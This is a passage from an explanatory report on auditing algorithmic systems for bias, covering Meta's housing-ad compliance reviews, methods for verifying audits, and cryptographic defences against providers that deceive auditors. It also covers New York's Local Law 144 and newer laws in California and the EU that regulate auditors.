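The match is strong evidence that Meta applied the formula correctly, but almost no evidence that the counts were right, because Meta sorted the impressions into groups before it sent the table. If Meta's software had put 1,000 impressions in the wrong group, both calculations would have used the wrong counts. Imana and colleagues make the same objection and add that the reviewer could not look inside Meta's systems, ran no test advertisements and received no information about costs.

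### When two correct programs disagree

An exact match is only possible if both sides define the measure in the same way. Fairness toolkits, the software libraries that calculate such measures, may define it differently. Suppose a hiring tool invites 50% of group A, 35% of group B and 60% of group C. A toolkit that divides by the highest selection rate gives group B an impact ratio of 0.58. A toolkit that divides by the rate of a reference group chosen by the client gives 0.70 if the client chooses group A.

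Summaries of equalised odds can differ even more. Suppose the share of qualified applicants a screening tool invites is 10 percentage points higher in group A than in group B, but the share of unqualified applicants it invites is 10 points higher in group B. A toolkit that reports the larger of the two gaps gives 10 points, while one that subtracts group B's rates from group A's and averages the results gives zero, because +10 and −10 cancel out.

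Small details of the code matter too. If the cut-off is a score of 4, one program may count everyone who scored 4 or more and another only those who scored above 4. In the study of Texas teaching applications described earlier, that difference would have changed which groups the language model appeared to favour.

An auditor can find most such disagreements by running each toolkit on a table small enough to check by hand, such as the table of 400 applicants in the first section. The table should include at least three groups, a few blank entries and some people exactly at the cut-off. If the toolkits still differ, the auditor needs to decide which definition the law or the contract requires, since most of the toolkits could easily use the wrong one.

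### Synthetic data with a known answer

The correct result is rarely known for real records, so the auditor has to create artificial records for which it is known. For the supermarket chain, the auditor could create 5,000 applicants in each group, set the invitation rates at exactly 50% and 35%, and check that the monitoring service reports a ratio of 0.70. Some of the artificial files should contain no gap between the groups, to check that the service does not report one.

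To test the alert, the auditor needs many files instead of one. Suppose the auditor simulates 1,000 months of a fair tool that invites half of all applicants, with 50 minority applicants a month. By the earlier calculation, the minority group's ratio should fall below 0.8 in about 60 of those months. If a service that says it uses the four-fifths rule raises 200 alerts for that group, or none, its software is not applying the rule as described.

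Guidehouse used synthetic data because records of individual users and impressions were not available. It invented 10 million users, each with a surname, an area and a sex, and matched them with 10,000 invented housing advertisements over ten days. Meta ran the data through its software and returned the results, which Guidehouse compared with its own calculations.

One comparison checked Meta's implementation of BISG, a method the company uses to estimate users' race. The two programs' average daily counts for each racial group differed by no more than about 0.02%. This shows that Meta implemented the method as intended, but not that the estimates are right, because two correct implementations of BISG will misclassify the same people.

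The reviewer also tested how Meta samples users. Each day, Meta draws a sample of up to 6,000 people from an advertisement's eligible audience instead of counting everyone in it. In the synthetic data, women made up 56.66% of the full audience, of Meta's samples and of the reviewer's own random samples. The reviewer therefore concluded, in the first of six observations, that Meta's sampling is consistent with random sampling and introduces no bias.

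The second observation was that coverage measured on samples can differ from coverage measured on the full audience. These are the figures at the 5% limit:

| | Sex | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Full synthetic audience | 79.43% | 53.48% |
| Reviewer's random samples | 79.32% | 53.46% |
| Meta's samples | 78.85% | 52.87% |

Random sampling lowers coverage slightly because chance differences push some advertisements over the limit. But Meta's samples lowered it by about 0.6 points, several times as much as the reviewer's samples, which were almost the same size. Perhaps Meta's individual samples vary more than random ones would while still having the right average. The comparison of averages behind the first observation could not have detected that. The error makes Meta's results look slightly worse, so it does not change the verdict, but the claim that Meta's sampling works like random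 sampling is less certain than the review suggests.

Synthetic data can also expose faults in the live system. According to Guidehouse's June review, further questions about an earlier synthetic test led Meta to discover that its live software had drawn too small a sample for some advertisements. Meta replaced the faulty component on 16 January 2024.

Because the invented users could not take part in Meta's auctions, the exercise tested only how Meta measures variance, not whether VRS reduces it. The reviewer also based the invented variances on figures from Meta's previous report, so the file may lack the kinds of unusual cases that an earlier error had hidden.

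### Changing the settings

An auditor next changes one setting at a time and reruns the calculation. For a hiring tool, these settings include the cut-off score, the time window and the smallest group size that the service reports. The auditor should tell the client if a reasonable alternative setting turns a pass into a fail.

Guidehouse's third and fourth observations came from examining two settings, privacy noise and the BISG cut-off. Meta adds random numbers to its counts by race, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can use the totals to identify a person's estimated race. Meta sets the BISG cut-off at 50%, and Guidehouse also tried 60%. The table shows coverage for estimated race among synthetic advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

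| Settings | Within 5% variance | Within 10% variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% cut-off, no noise | 53.48% | 78.05% |
| 50% cut-off, with noise (30 runs) | 54.06% | 78.61% |
| 60% cut-off, no noise | 52.20% | 80.54% |

In the synthetic data, coverage was higher with noise than without it in all 30 runs, at both limits. Meta had argued that noise increases variance on average and so should not make its results look better. The reviewer found that noise can raise coverage when many advertisements lie just above a limit, so that noise moves some of them below it, or when many have very few impressions in some groups, where Meta's software replaces negative counts with zero.

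In the real data, more advertisements fell just below each limit than just above it, which rules out the first explanation. The reviewer accepted the second practice as standard and did not estimate its effect on real advertisements. If the effect was about 0.6 points, as in the synthetic data, Meta would still have met its targets.

Noise matters much more for a single advertisement. In the most extreme case, 30 runs on identical data gave variances from 3.12% to 14.07%, so the same advertisement could meet the 5% limit in one run and exceed the 10% limit in another. Coverage across thousands of advertisements is fairly stable because such errors tend to cancel out, but an advertiser could not rely on the figure for one campaign.

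The higher BISG cut-off raised coverage by about 2.5 percentage points at the 10% limit and lowered it by 1.3 at the 5% limit. Meta exceeded its race target at the 10% limit by only 1.3 points in the June review and 3.7 in the October one. The 50% cut-off does not seem to have made Meta's results look better overall, and the reviewer called it reasonable because academics, companies and regulators commonly use it.

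Common use is a fair defence of the choice, but it does not make the estimates accurate. In the mortgage study described earlier, a stricter cut-off increased the error in the measured gaps. Auditors can try 60% instead of 50% to see how sensitive the result is to the cut-off, but they would need a sample of people whose race they know to measure how wrong it is.

### Tracing missing records

To find lost records, an auditor has to start from the source, because a person missing from the report is impossible to find there. At the supermarket chain, the auditor could draw 60 applications at random from the system that receives them and follow each one into the monthly figures. If 5% of applications go missing on the way, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

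1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The auditor then needs to find out why it disappeared and whether the same cause affects one group more than others.

With no individual records to follow, Guidehouse compared totals instead. An advertisement has the same number of impressions whether one counts them by sex or by race, so a difference between the two totals means that some impressions are missing from at least one of them. The totals for actual impressions differed by more than 20% for about 1.67% of advertisements, and those for potential impressions by more than 20% for about 0.43%. This was the sixth observation, and Meta gave four reasons for it:

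- It could not determine the user's area, which BISG needs.
- The area had fewer than 100 adult residents.
- The advertisement had fewer than ten users in its eligible or actual audience, too few for Meta to run BISG.
- The user had not given their sex as male or female.

The reviewer tested whether the missing people could change the verdict without knowing which groups they belonged to. It assumed the worst case, in which every advertisement with such a difference had missed both limits, and recalculated. Coverage for race at the 10% limit fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the required 80.1%. This is a good method for any audit with gaps in its data, because a verdict that holds in the worst case does not depend on an explanation from the audited firm.

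However, the comparison cannot detect impressions that are missing from both totals, such as those shown to users whose sex and area are both unknown. It also cannot detect an advertisement that is missing from the table entirely. The June review reports that Meta had left out some advertisements that advertisers had labelled as housing and also as another restricted category, such as credit or employment. When Guidehouse added them back, Meta still met its targets.

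The fifth observation concerned samples that were smaller than Meta had requested. The reviewer treated any sample of more than 385 users as large enough, because that size gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points. That standard is too loose because one of the limits is also 5%, so an advertisement with no true disparity by sex could come close to that limit through sampling error alone. With the usual 6,000 users, the margin is only about 1.3 points. This probably had little effect here, because only about 0.5% of advertisements had a sample of 385 or fewer on any day. Counting all of them as failures would lower coverage by at most about half a point.

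### A test that the firm does not control

Meta handled all the evidence described so far. Imana and colleagues instead bought advertisements as ordinary customers and ran each one twice, once with VRS and once without. They switched the system on by declaring an advertisement to be about housing. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing advertisements, so the researchers used advertisements on other subjects: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

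The researchers aimed the advertisements at lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people it reaches, so the researchers arranged the lists so that they could infer race from location. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. Combining six advertisements, two attributes (race and sex) and three separate audiences gave 36 pairs.

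In all 18 pairs that tested variance by race, it was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. With VRS, it was below 5% in 15 of those pairs. The reviewer's calculations could not provide this evidence, because they established that Meta met its targets but not that VRS was the reason. Variance by sex was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of the 18 pairs that tested it, so much of Meta's high coverage for sex may owe little to the system.

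The researchers who ran the outside test could not see the potential impressions, so they estimated the target mix from the average audience of their own VRS advertisements, which was 42% Black and 58% white. VRS advertisements will tend to look accurate against that average even if the true target is somewhat different. The result is therefore convincing evidence that VRS pulls different advertisements towards a similar mix, but weaker evidence that this is the mix the settlement requires.

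The researchers also found that advertisements with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached, which the compliance figures do not show. These are largely the same finding, because the budgets were fixed. For the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement with VRS in four of six pairs, an example of levelling down. The researchers ran the two copies on separate audiences so that they would not compete with each other. Differences in competition from other advertisers may therefore explain part of the result in any one pair.

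Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit advertisements, for which the settlement set no targets. When the researchers declared the hair advertisement to be about housing, about 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they declared it to be about employment or credit, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without VRS. The test used only one advertisement on three audiences, but the difference is large. A good review of VRS for housing advertisements is evidently not enough to show that it works for other types.

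Higher costs may be avoidable. In another 36 comparisons, the researchers divided the budget equally among four campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex. This generally reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Housing advertisers could not do this themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting by protected characteristics. The researchers suggest that Meta could divide the budgets for them, but a separate budget for each race would have to comply with the legal limits on using protected attributes described earlier.

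### What the settlement's measures leave out

Even a flawless check of coverage would not show how many people had a fair chance to see a housing advertisement. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. Its variance is zero if the potential impressions are evenly split between men and women, because the calculation counts displays rather than people. They recommend using reach, the number of different people who see the advertisement.

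Coverage also counts every advertisement equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. The researchers examined 32,867 political advertisements with a total of 1.3 billion impressions and found that the largest 19% accounted for about 79% of the impressions. For race, the settlement allows 19% of advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions to exceed the 10% limit. If these were the largest ones, about four fifths of the impressions could fall outside the standard.

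Housing advertisements may have a different pattern. In the October review, coverage was slightly higher for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider set. This is mildly reassuring, but coverage could still be different for the very largest campaigns. A reviewer could check this by reporting coverage separately for several sizes of advertisement.

Ebadolahi (2025) points out that VRS considers only race and sex, and each separately, so it could miss a disparity that affects Black women in particular. The point appears in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn based on the same research.

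### After the October review

The Justice Department's case page lists five reviews, the last from October 2024 and revised that December. That page and the department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025) are both dated January 2025. The settlement required a compliance report every four months, and the department had announced that court oversight and regular review would continue until 27 June 2026. About five more reviews should therefore have followed, but neither page lists them or shows whether Meta continued to meet its targets after August 2024.

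Less is known about the months since oversight ended. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published policies, recorded a Meta help page on 10 August 2026 that still listed housing among its special categories of advertisement. The page shows that Meta still treated housing advertisements separately, but it does not show whether VRS was still running or whether anyone outside Meta was checking it. Without a new review, the 2024 figures should not count as evidence about today's system.

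### Wider access for reviewers

Because an audited firm can shape what an auditor sees, the simplest defence is to let the auditor obtain more of the evidence directly. Imana and colleagues, who ran test advertisements themselves, argue that reviewers should do the same. They also propose privacy-protected access to the values that determine who wins Meta's auctions, which would let a reviewer examine the system's decisions instead of adding up its totals.

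Reviewers also need access at the right time. Guidehouse notes that Meta's systems hold the full eligible audience for an advertisement only briefly before sampling it, because storing it would take too much space. A reviewer who arrived months later would have no complete audience to check, even with unlimited access. The parties would have to agree before the reporting period that Meta will keep full records for a random selection of advertisements, and the reviewer should choose them.

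Keeping such records conflicts with the privacy of the people in them, and Meta designed its measurements to avoid a lasting record of anyone's estimated race. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the selected records briefly, let the reviewer work on them inside Meta's systems, and then delete them. This would take more work than sending a table of totals every four months, but the reviewer could test the counts that every other figure depends on.

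### Queries that the provider cannot recognise

Software that scores applicants or borrowers allows another defence, because an auditor can submit test cases and read the answers. The audit is useful only if the provider gives the auditor the same answers it would give a customer. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a way to keep the provider from knowing which answers the auditor uses:

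1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large pool of test cases.
2. The provider runs its model on the whole pool and sends the auditor a short cryptographic fingerprint of the answers. The fingerprint does not reveal the answers, but it allows the auditor to detect later changes to them.
3. The auditor picks some of the cases at random and requests their answers in encrypted form. A technique called private information retrieval lets the provider's computer return the right answers without revealing to the provider which ones they are.
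4. The auditor calculates the gap between groups from those answers.

The auditor also includes some cases whose true answers it already knows, for instance because it obtained them earlier through the provider's public service. A mismatch on any of these exposes the deception. If a share s of the provider's answers is false, the auditor has k known cases, and q is the chance that a known case looks like any other to the provider, then:

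probability of detection = 1 − (1 − q × s)ᵏ

If 5% of answers are false and q is 0.8, an auditor has an 18% chance of detection with five known cases and an 87% chance with 50. Hiding the selection helps because a provider must then give false answers across the whole pool to mislead the auditor reliably, which makes a mismatch more likely.

Godinot and colleagues calculated how much hidden queries would help against a provider trying to conceal half of its gap in selection rates. The table compares an ordinary audit with one that uses hidden queries, given 50 known cases.

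| Data and groups compared | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, sex | 44% | 68% |
| Credit-card defaults, sex | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of detection often nearly doubles, but this helps little when the chance was very small to begin with. In the Twitter data, the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool and the gap was under one percentage point, so very few false answers could hide half the gap. Adding more cases from small groups to the pool would improve detection, as would having more known cases. With five known cases, even the COMPAS comparison by race has a detection rate of only 21%. All these figures come from the formula, not from attempts to deceive a real auditor.

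The computing requirements are low. Retrieving one answer took about a millisecond from a 128-kibibyte store, which holds about a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte store. An audit that retrieved 1,000 answers from the smaller store would take about a second and transfer about 8 megabytes of data. These figures exclude the one-off preparation. The provider also has to run its model on more cases than the auditor will use, twice as many in the experiments. This takes very little computing for a credit-scoring formula but could take a lot for a large language model.

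The method protects the answers for an agreed pool, and its value depends on how well that pool represents real applicants. It would not suit Meta's system, because an ad's audience depends on live competition with other advertisers, so the same test case could have a different result an hour later.

### Proofs that the audited model is the deployed one

A provider could answer every test case honestly and still use a different model for its customers, perhaps because it updated the model the week after the audit. Cryptographic proofs can show that customers get the model that was audited. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model, and the auditor tests the model that matches it. For each later decision, the provider supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the fingerprinted model produced that answer from that input but doesn't reveal how the model works.

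Godinot and colleagues cite several systems built on this idea. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) use such proofs to support audits that reveal neither the model nor its data. Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023) prove that a provider trained a decision tree in a way that meets a fairness requirement. Franzese and colleagues (2025) come closer to continuous auditing, with certificates that cover the data a model receives while in use. Secure hardware is an alternative. A protected chip can certify which program it runs, but everyone then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

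The main drawback is the computation required. Godinot and colleagues warn that cryptographic protocols may need a great deal of it, and that they usually need the provider's active cooperation. Running a neural network on encrypted inputs would let an auditor hide its queries without agreeing on a pool first, but it requires encrypted calculations at every layer and often changes to the model. Retrieving a stored answer takes a single, much lighter calculation.

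An auditor could reduce the work of proving by asking for proofs of only a few decisions. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions a month and records a fingerprint of each input and answer at the time. The auditor later chooses 60 decisions at random and asks for proofs of those. By the same arithmetic as for missing applications, this has about a 95% chance of exposing a lender that used a different model for 5% of its decisions. It works only if the lender cannot alter the records after learning which decisions the auditor has chosen.

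A valid proof covers only the calculation. If a lender enters an applicant's income incorrectly, the proof will still show that the approved model processed the figure entered. If the supermarket chain raises its cut-off, the gap between groups' invitation rates can widen even though the provider can prove that every score came from the audited model.

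## Who may act as an auditor and who checks the auditors

All the checks in the previous section depend on an auditor who is competent and willing to report unfavorable results. Few laws specify who may do this work. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring tools, so most of the evidence comes from New York.

### What New York City requires

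The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Employers may not use a covered tool for hiring or promotion in the city unless it has had such an audit within the past year. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the details.

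The rule covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify candidates, but only if the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors. If the supermarket chain gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, experience 35% and a recruiter's opinion 25%, the law applies. It no longer applies if the chain lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the recruiter's to 35%. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also excludes tools that search résumé banks or invite people to apply.

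The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group with scores above the median for all applicants. The scoring rate can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants and 50 in each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If an employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them come from one group and 5 from the other, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

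The rule's example of a scoring tool, which rates applicants for "culture fit", shows how unstable ratios for small groups can be. Of its 168 applicants, four are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, and three of those four score above the median. Their rate of 75% ties with Hispanic men's as the highest. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to about 0.75. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4% of it. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though that is large enough for a precise figure. The department has set no standard for statistical significance.

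Auditors must normally use records of the tool's past decisions, which can come from several employers. The guidance forbids inferring anyone's race or sex, so an auditor cannot use BISG. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data, for which the department has set no requirements.

An auditor is not independent if it helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. An ordinary audit fee evidently does not count as such an interest, because employers are expected to arrange the audit under the law and the guidance allows vendors to commission one. Auditors do not need the department's approval, and the department does not keep a list of them.

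The employer must publish on its website the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the date it began using the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. It does not have to send the audit to the city, and Local Law 144 does not require it to act on a bad result, though other discrimination laws still apply.

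*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law also does not specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An auditor can do more than the minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, for example, adds criteria for the client's governance and risk assessment.

### Why few employers publish an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, since they may not use a scoring tool or may give its score too little weight for the law to apply. Outsiders cannot tell which employers are exempt, so the researchers could not count those that broke the law. They call this situation "null compliance".

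An employer with a bad result also has a reason to keep it private, because publishing a low impact ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues note that such a case could cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, which comes to $547,500 a year for a single violation. The published results may therefore look better than those of the tools in general use.

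For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits by 11 auditing organisations, with each audit covering one tool and position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which erased the public record of earlier results.

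Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the smaller sample of Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 independent ratios and each had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one falling below it would be about 56%.

Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far those people could change each ratio if they all belonged to the group in question. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 known applicants from one group, the highest rate for any group is 50%, and the records omit the group of 20 more people. The group's true selection rate could be anywhere between:

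45 / (100 + 20) = 37.5% and (45 + 20) / (100 + 20) ≈ 54.2%

The reported ratio of 0.90 could therefore be as low as 0.75. Across the audits with the necessary information, 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 on this assumption. That share is a worst case, since the same missing people cannot belong to every group at once. It fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing people were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants.

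About 16% of the reports used test data. In some of these, every group had the same selection rate. In others, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show how the tool treats people.

Auditors also complain about the law. In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, who described great difficulty in getting data from employers and vendors. The law requires the employer to obtain the audit but places no duty on the vendor, which usually holds the model and often the records. The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also list data requirements and reliability among the law's difficulties. They work for Eticas, which built software to automate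 these audits.

### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

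*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. Because the 17 are potential violations rather than companies, the count does not mean that about half of the companies broke the law. The sample also gives no information about employers that use a covered tool and have published no audit, which is probably the more serious kind of violation.

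The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Routing every call correctly would not have helped much, because applicants rarely know that a tool scored their application, let alone how much weight the score had.

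The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one partly, and promised to track complaints, check that audits are renewed every year and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The first two refusals matter most, because the department will still learn little about employers that publish nothing.

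Since then, the New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Laws that stop short of ordering an audit

The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes newer state laws that rely on notices and bans on discrimination instead of mandatory audits. The table compares them with New York's law, the two California laws and the EU's AI Act.

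| Law | Independent bias audit required? | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, every year | Audit, publication and notice | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | No | No discriminatory effect; notice to employees | January 2026 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | No | Notice to applicants and employees | October 2027 |
| California, SB 813 | No | State sets criteria for verification organisations | Criteria due by January 2028 |
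| California, AB 1405 | No | Auditors must register | January 2029 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not for most hiring and credit tools | Providers check data and monitor systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |

In Connecticut, courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in a discrimination case, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily. As of June 2026, Illinois had postponed its rulemaking, so the details of its notices were not yet settled.

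Colorado's 2024 AI act required deployers of high-risk systems to complete yearly impact assessments covering the risk of discrimination, either themselves or through a contractor. In August 2025 lawmakers moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Later amendments may have changed the 2024 text that employers rely on.

### California's register of auditors

California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither orders anyone to have a bias audit.

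SB 813 creates a category of auditors called "independent verification organizations", which the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for this status and procedures for suspending or ending it by 1 January 2028. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge the companies they assess market rates, but payment may not depend on the result. They must also report each year on their methods and any changes to their funding that affect their independence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under these standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

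The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary. The software industry group BSA objected that lawmakers should decide where independent verification is needed before regulating the organisations that perform it. The counterargument is that a state cannot sensibly require audits before competent auditors exist. An analyst quoted by MLex (2026) expects the two laws to prepare the way for audit requirements.

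AB 1405 is stricter because, from 1 January 2029, it bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the agency. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines such an audit as one that assesses controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". A bias audit that an employer orders only for its own information may therefore fall outside the law.

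Registered auditors must follow these rules on independence:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as one.
- It may not audit its own work, including any system or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.
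- Someone who held a responsible role in the matter under audit at the client within the past 12 months may not work on the audit.

The ban on auditing one's own work could affect continuous monitoring services. Under the law, an auditor's report should describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each problem, so an auditor may suggest a correction. But if the service also builds the correction into the client's tool, it probably cannot conduct the covered audit of that correction. A service that runs a client's bias monitoring as one of the client's own controls may face the same restriction. The agency can issue regulations and could clarify this.

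The client's report must also disclose the audit's limits, including gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Auditors must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years. The law does not require anyone to publish the report.

Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency may investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, but it must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. The agency must also display a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

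### What the EU asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act places most of the work on the provider. The provider of a high-risk system must examine the data used to train and test it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. After selling the system, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents.

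These duties come closer to continuous auditing than New York's yearly calculation does, but the Act doesn't require an independent auditor to perform them. Providers of most hiring and credit tools assess their own compliance before sale. Government-approved outside bodies, called notified bodies, mainly assess products that already need outside checks, such as many medical devices, and some biometric systems. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio.

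Dividing the work between provider and employer can also leave neither with all the data needed to monitor for bias. A provider may know how its tool scores people but not which cut-off an employer uses or whom it hires. The employer has that information but may not have recorded anyone's ethnicity, and the EU's rules on sensitive data allow but do not require it to collect this data. A monitoring plan works only if their contract specifies who measures what.

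The 2026 amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Before December 2027, an EU employer's main legal reason to check a hiring tool for bias is ordinary discrimination and data protection law.

### What a certificate attests

Standards can set out how auditors should work, but a certificate may cover much less than a buyer assumes. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling the risks of AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the organisations that audit and certify such management systems, including their competence and impartiality. An accreditation body can use it to check a certifier, which then checks the company.

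Suppose the supermarket chain's provider holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier. The certificate attests that the provider's management system meets the standard, for instance by including a procedure for assessing risks and making someone responsible for it. The tool could still have an impact ratio of 0.70 at the chain.

IEEE 7003, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, deals with bias more directly. It sets out a process for identifying the people a system affects, checking how well the data represent them, and documenting decisions about bias throughout the system's life. A statement of conformity would attest that the developer followed this process, but not that the gap between groups is below some limit.

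European standards bodies have been drafting standards for the AI Act, including ones on managing bias, the quality of datasets and providers' quality management. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider that advertises compliance with a draft does not get this presumption.

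A client who wants evidence about a tool's actual decisions still needs an audit with counts for each group. A certificate is more useful for judging whether the provider is likely to notice and deal with a problem between audits.

### Do auditors go easy on the clients who pay them?

An auditor who reports a serious problem may lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor. New York lets employers pick any auditor that meets the definition of independence, and Meta proposed and paid the reviewer of its housing advertisements, though the Justice Department had to consent. SB 813 bars payments that depend on the result, but a dissatisfied client can still hire a different organisation next time.

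The best evidence about this incentive comes from pollution audits. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors chosen and paid by factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen set of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

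The evidence from New York is less clear. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", sometimes when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool, which could mean that the auditor is lenient or that employers don't publish failures. But client-paid auditors reported ratios below 0.8 in more than half of all the audits.

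The rule prescribes the formula, so auditors have little room for leniency in the arithmetic, but they have more in choosing the data and comparison group. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Dividing by a lower rate raises every group's ratio, which could benefit the client. The researchers attribute most of these cases to different interpretations of which groups to include, so they are not proof of favouritism.

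Accreditation is one possible safeguard for client-paid audits. It can exclude incompetent auditors and give the rest a status they could lose, but an accreditor that checks procedures may never recalculate a result. Accreditation would be more useful if the accreditor also re-examined finished audits.

An auditor that could be sued for a careless report has a reason to be thorough. But employers also fear being sued over what the auditor finds, and New York gives them no legal protection for publishing the findings. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings confidential. Such a review may help an employer fix its audit, but it doesn't inform the public.

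Public reports let outsiders check an auditor's work, as Gerchick and colleagues did with the missing data. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to a central public register, keep old versions available and use a machine-readable format. These changes would cost little, but they would not reveal errors in the counts, because the figures in a published table can add up correctly even when they are wrong.

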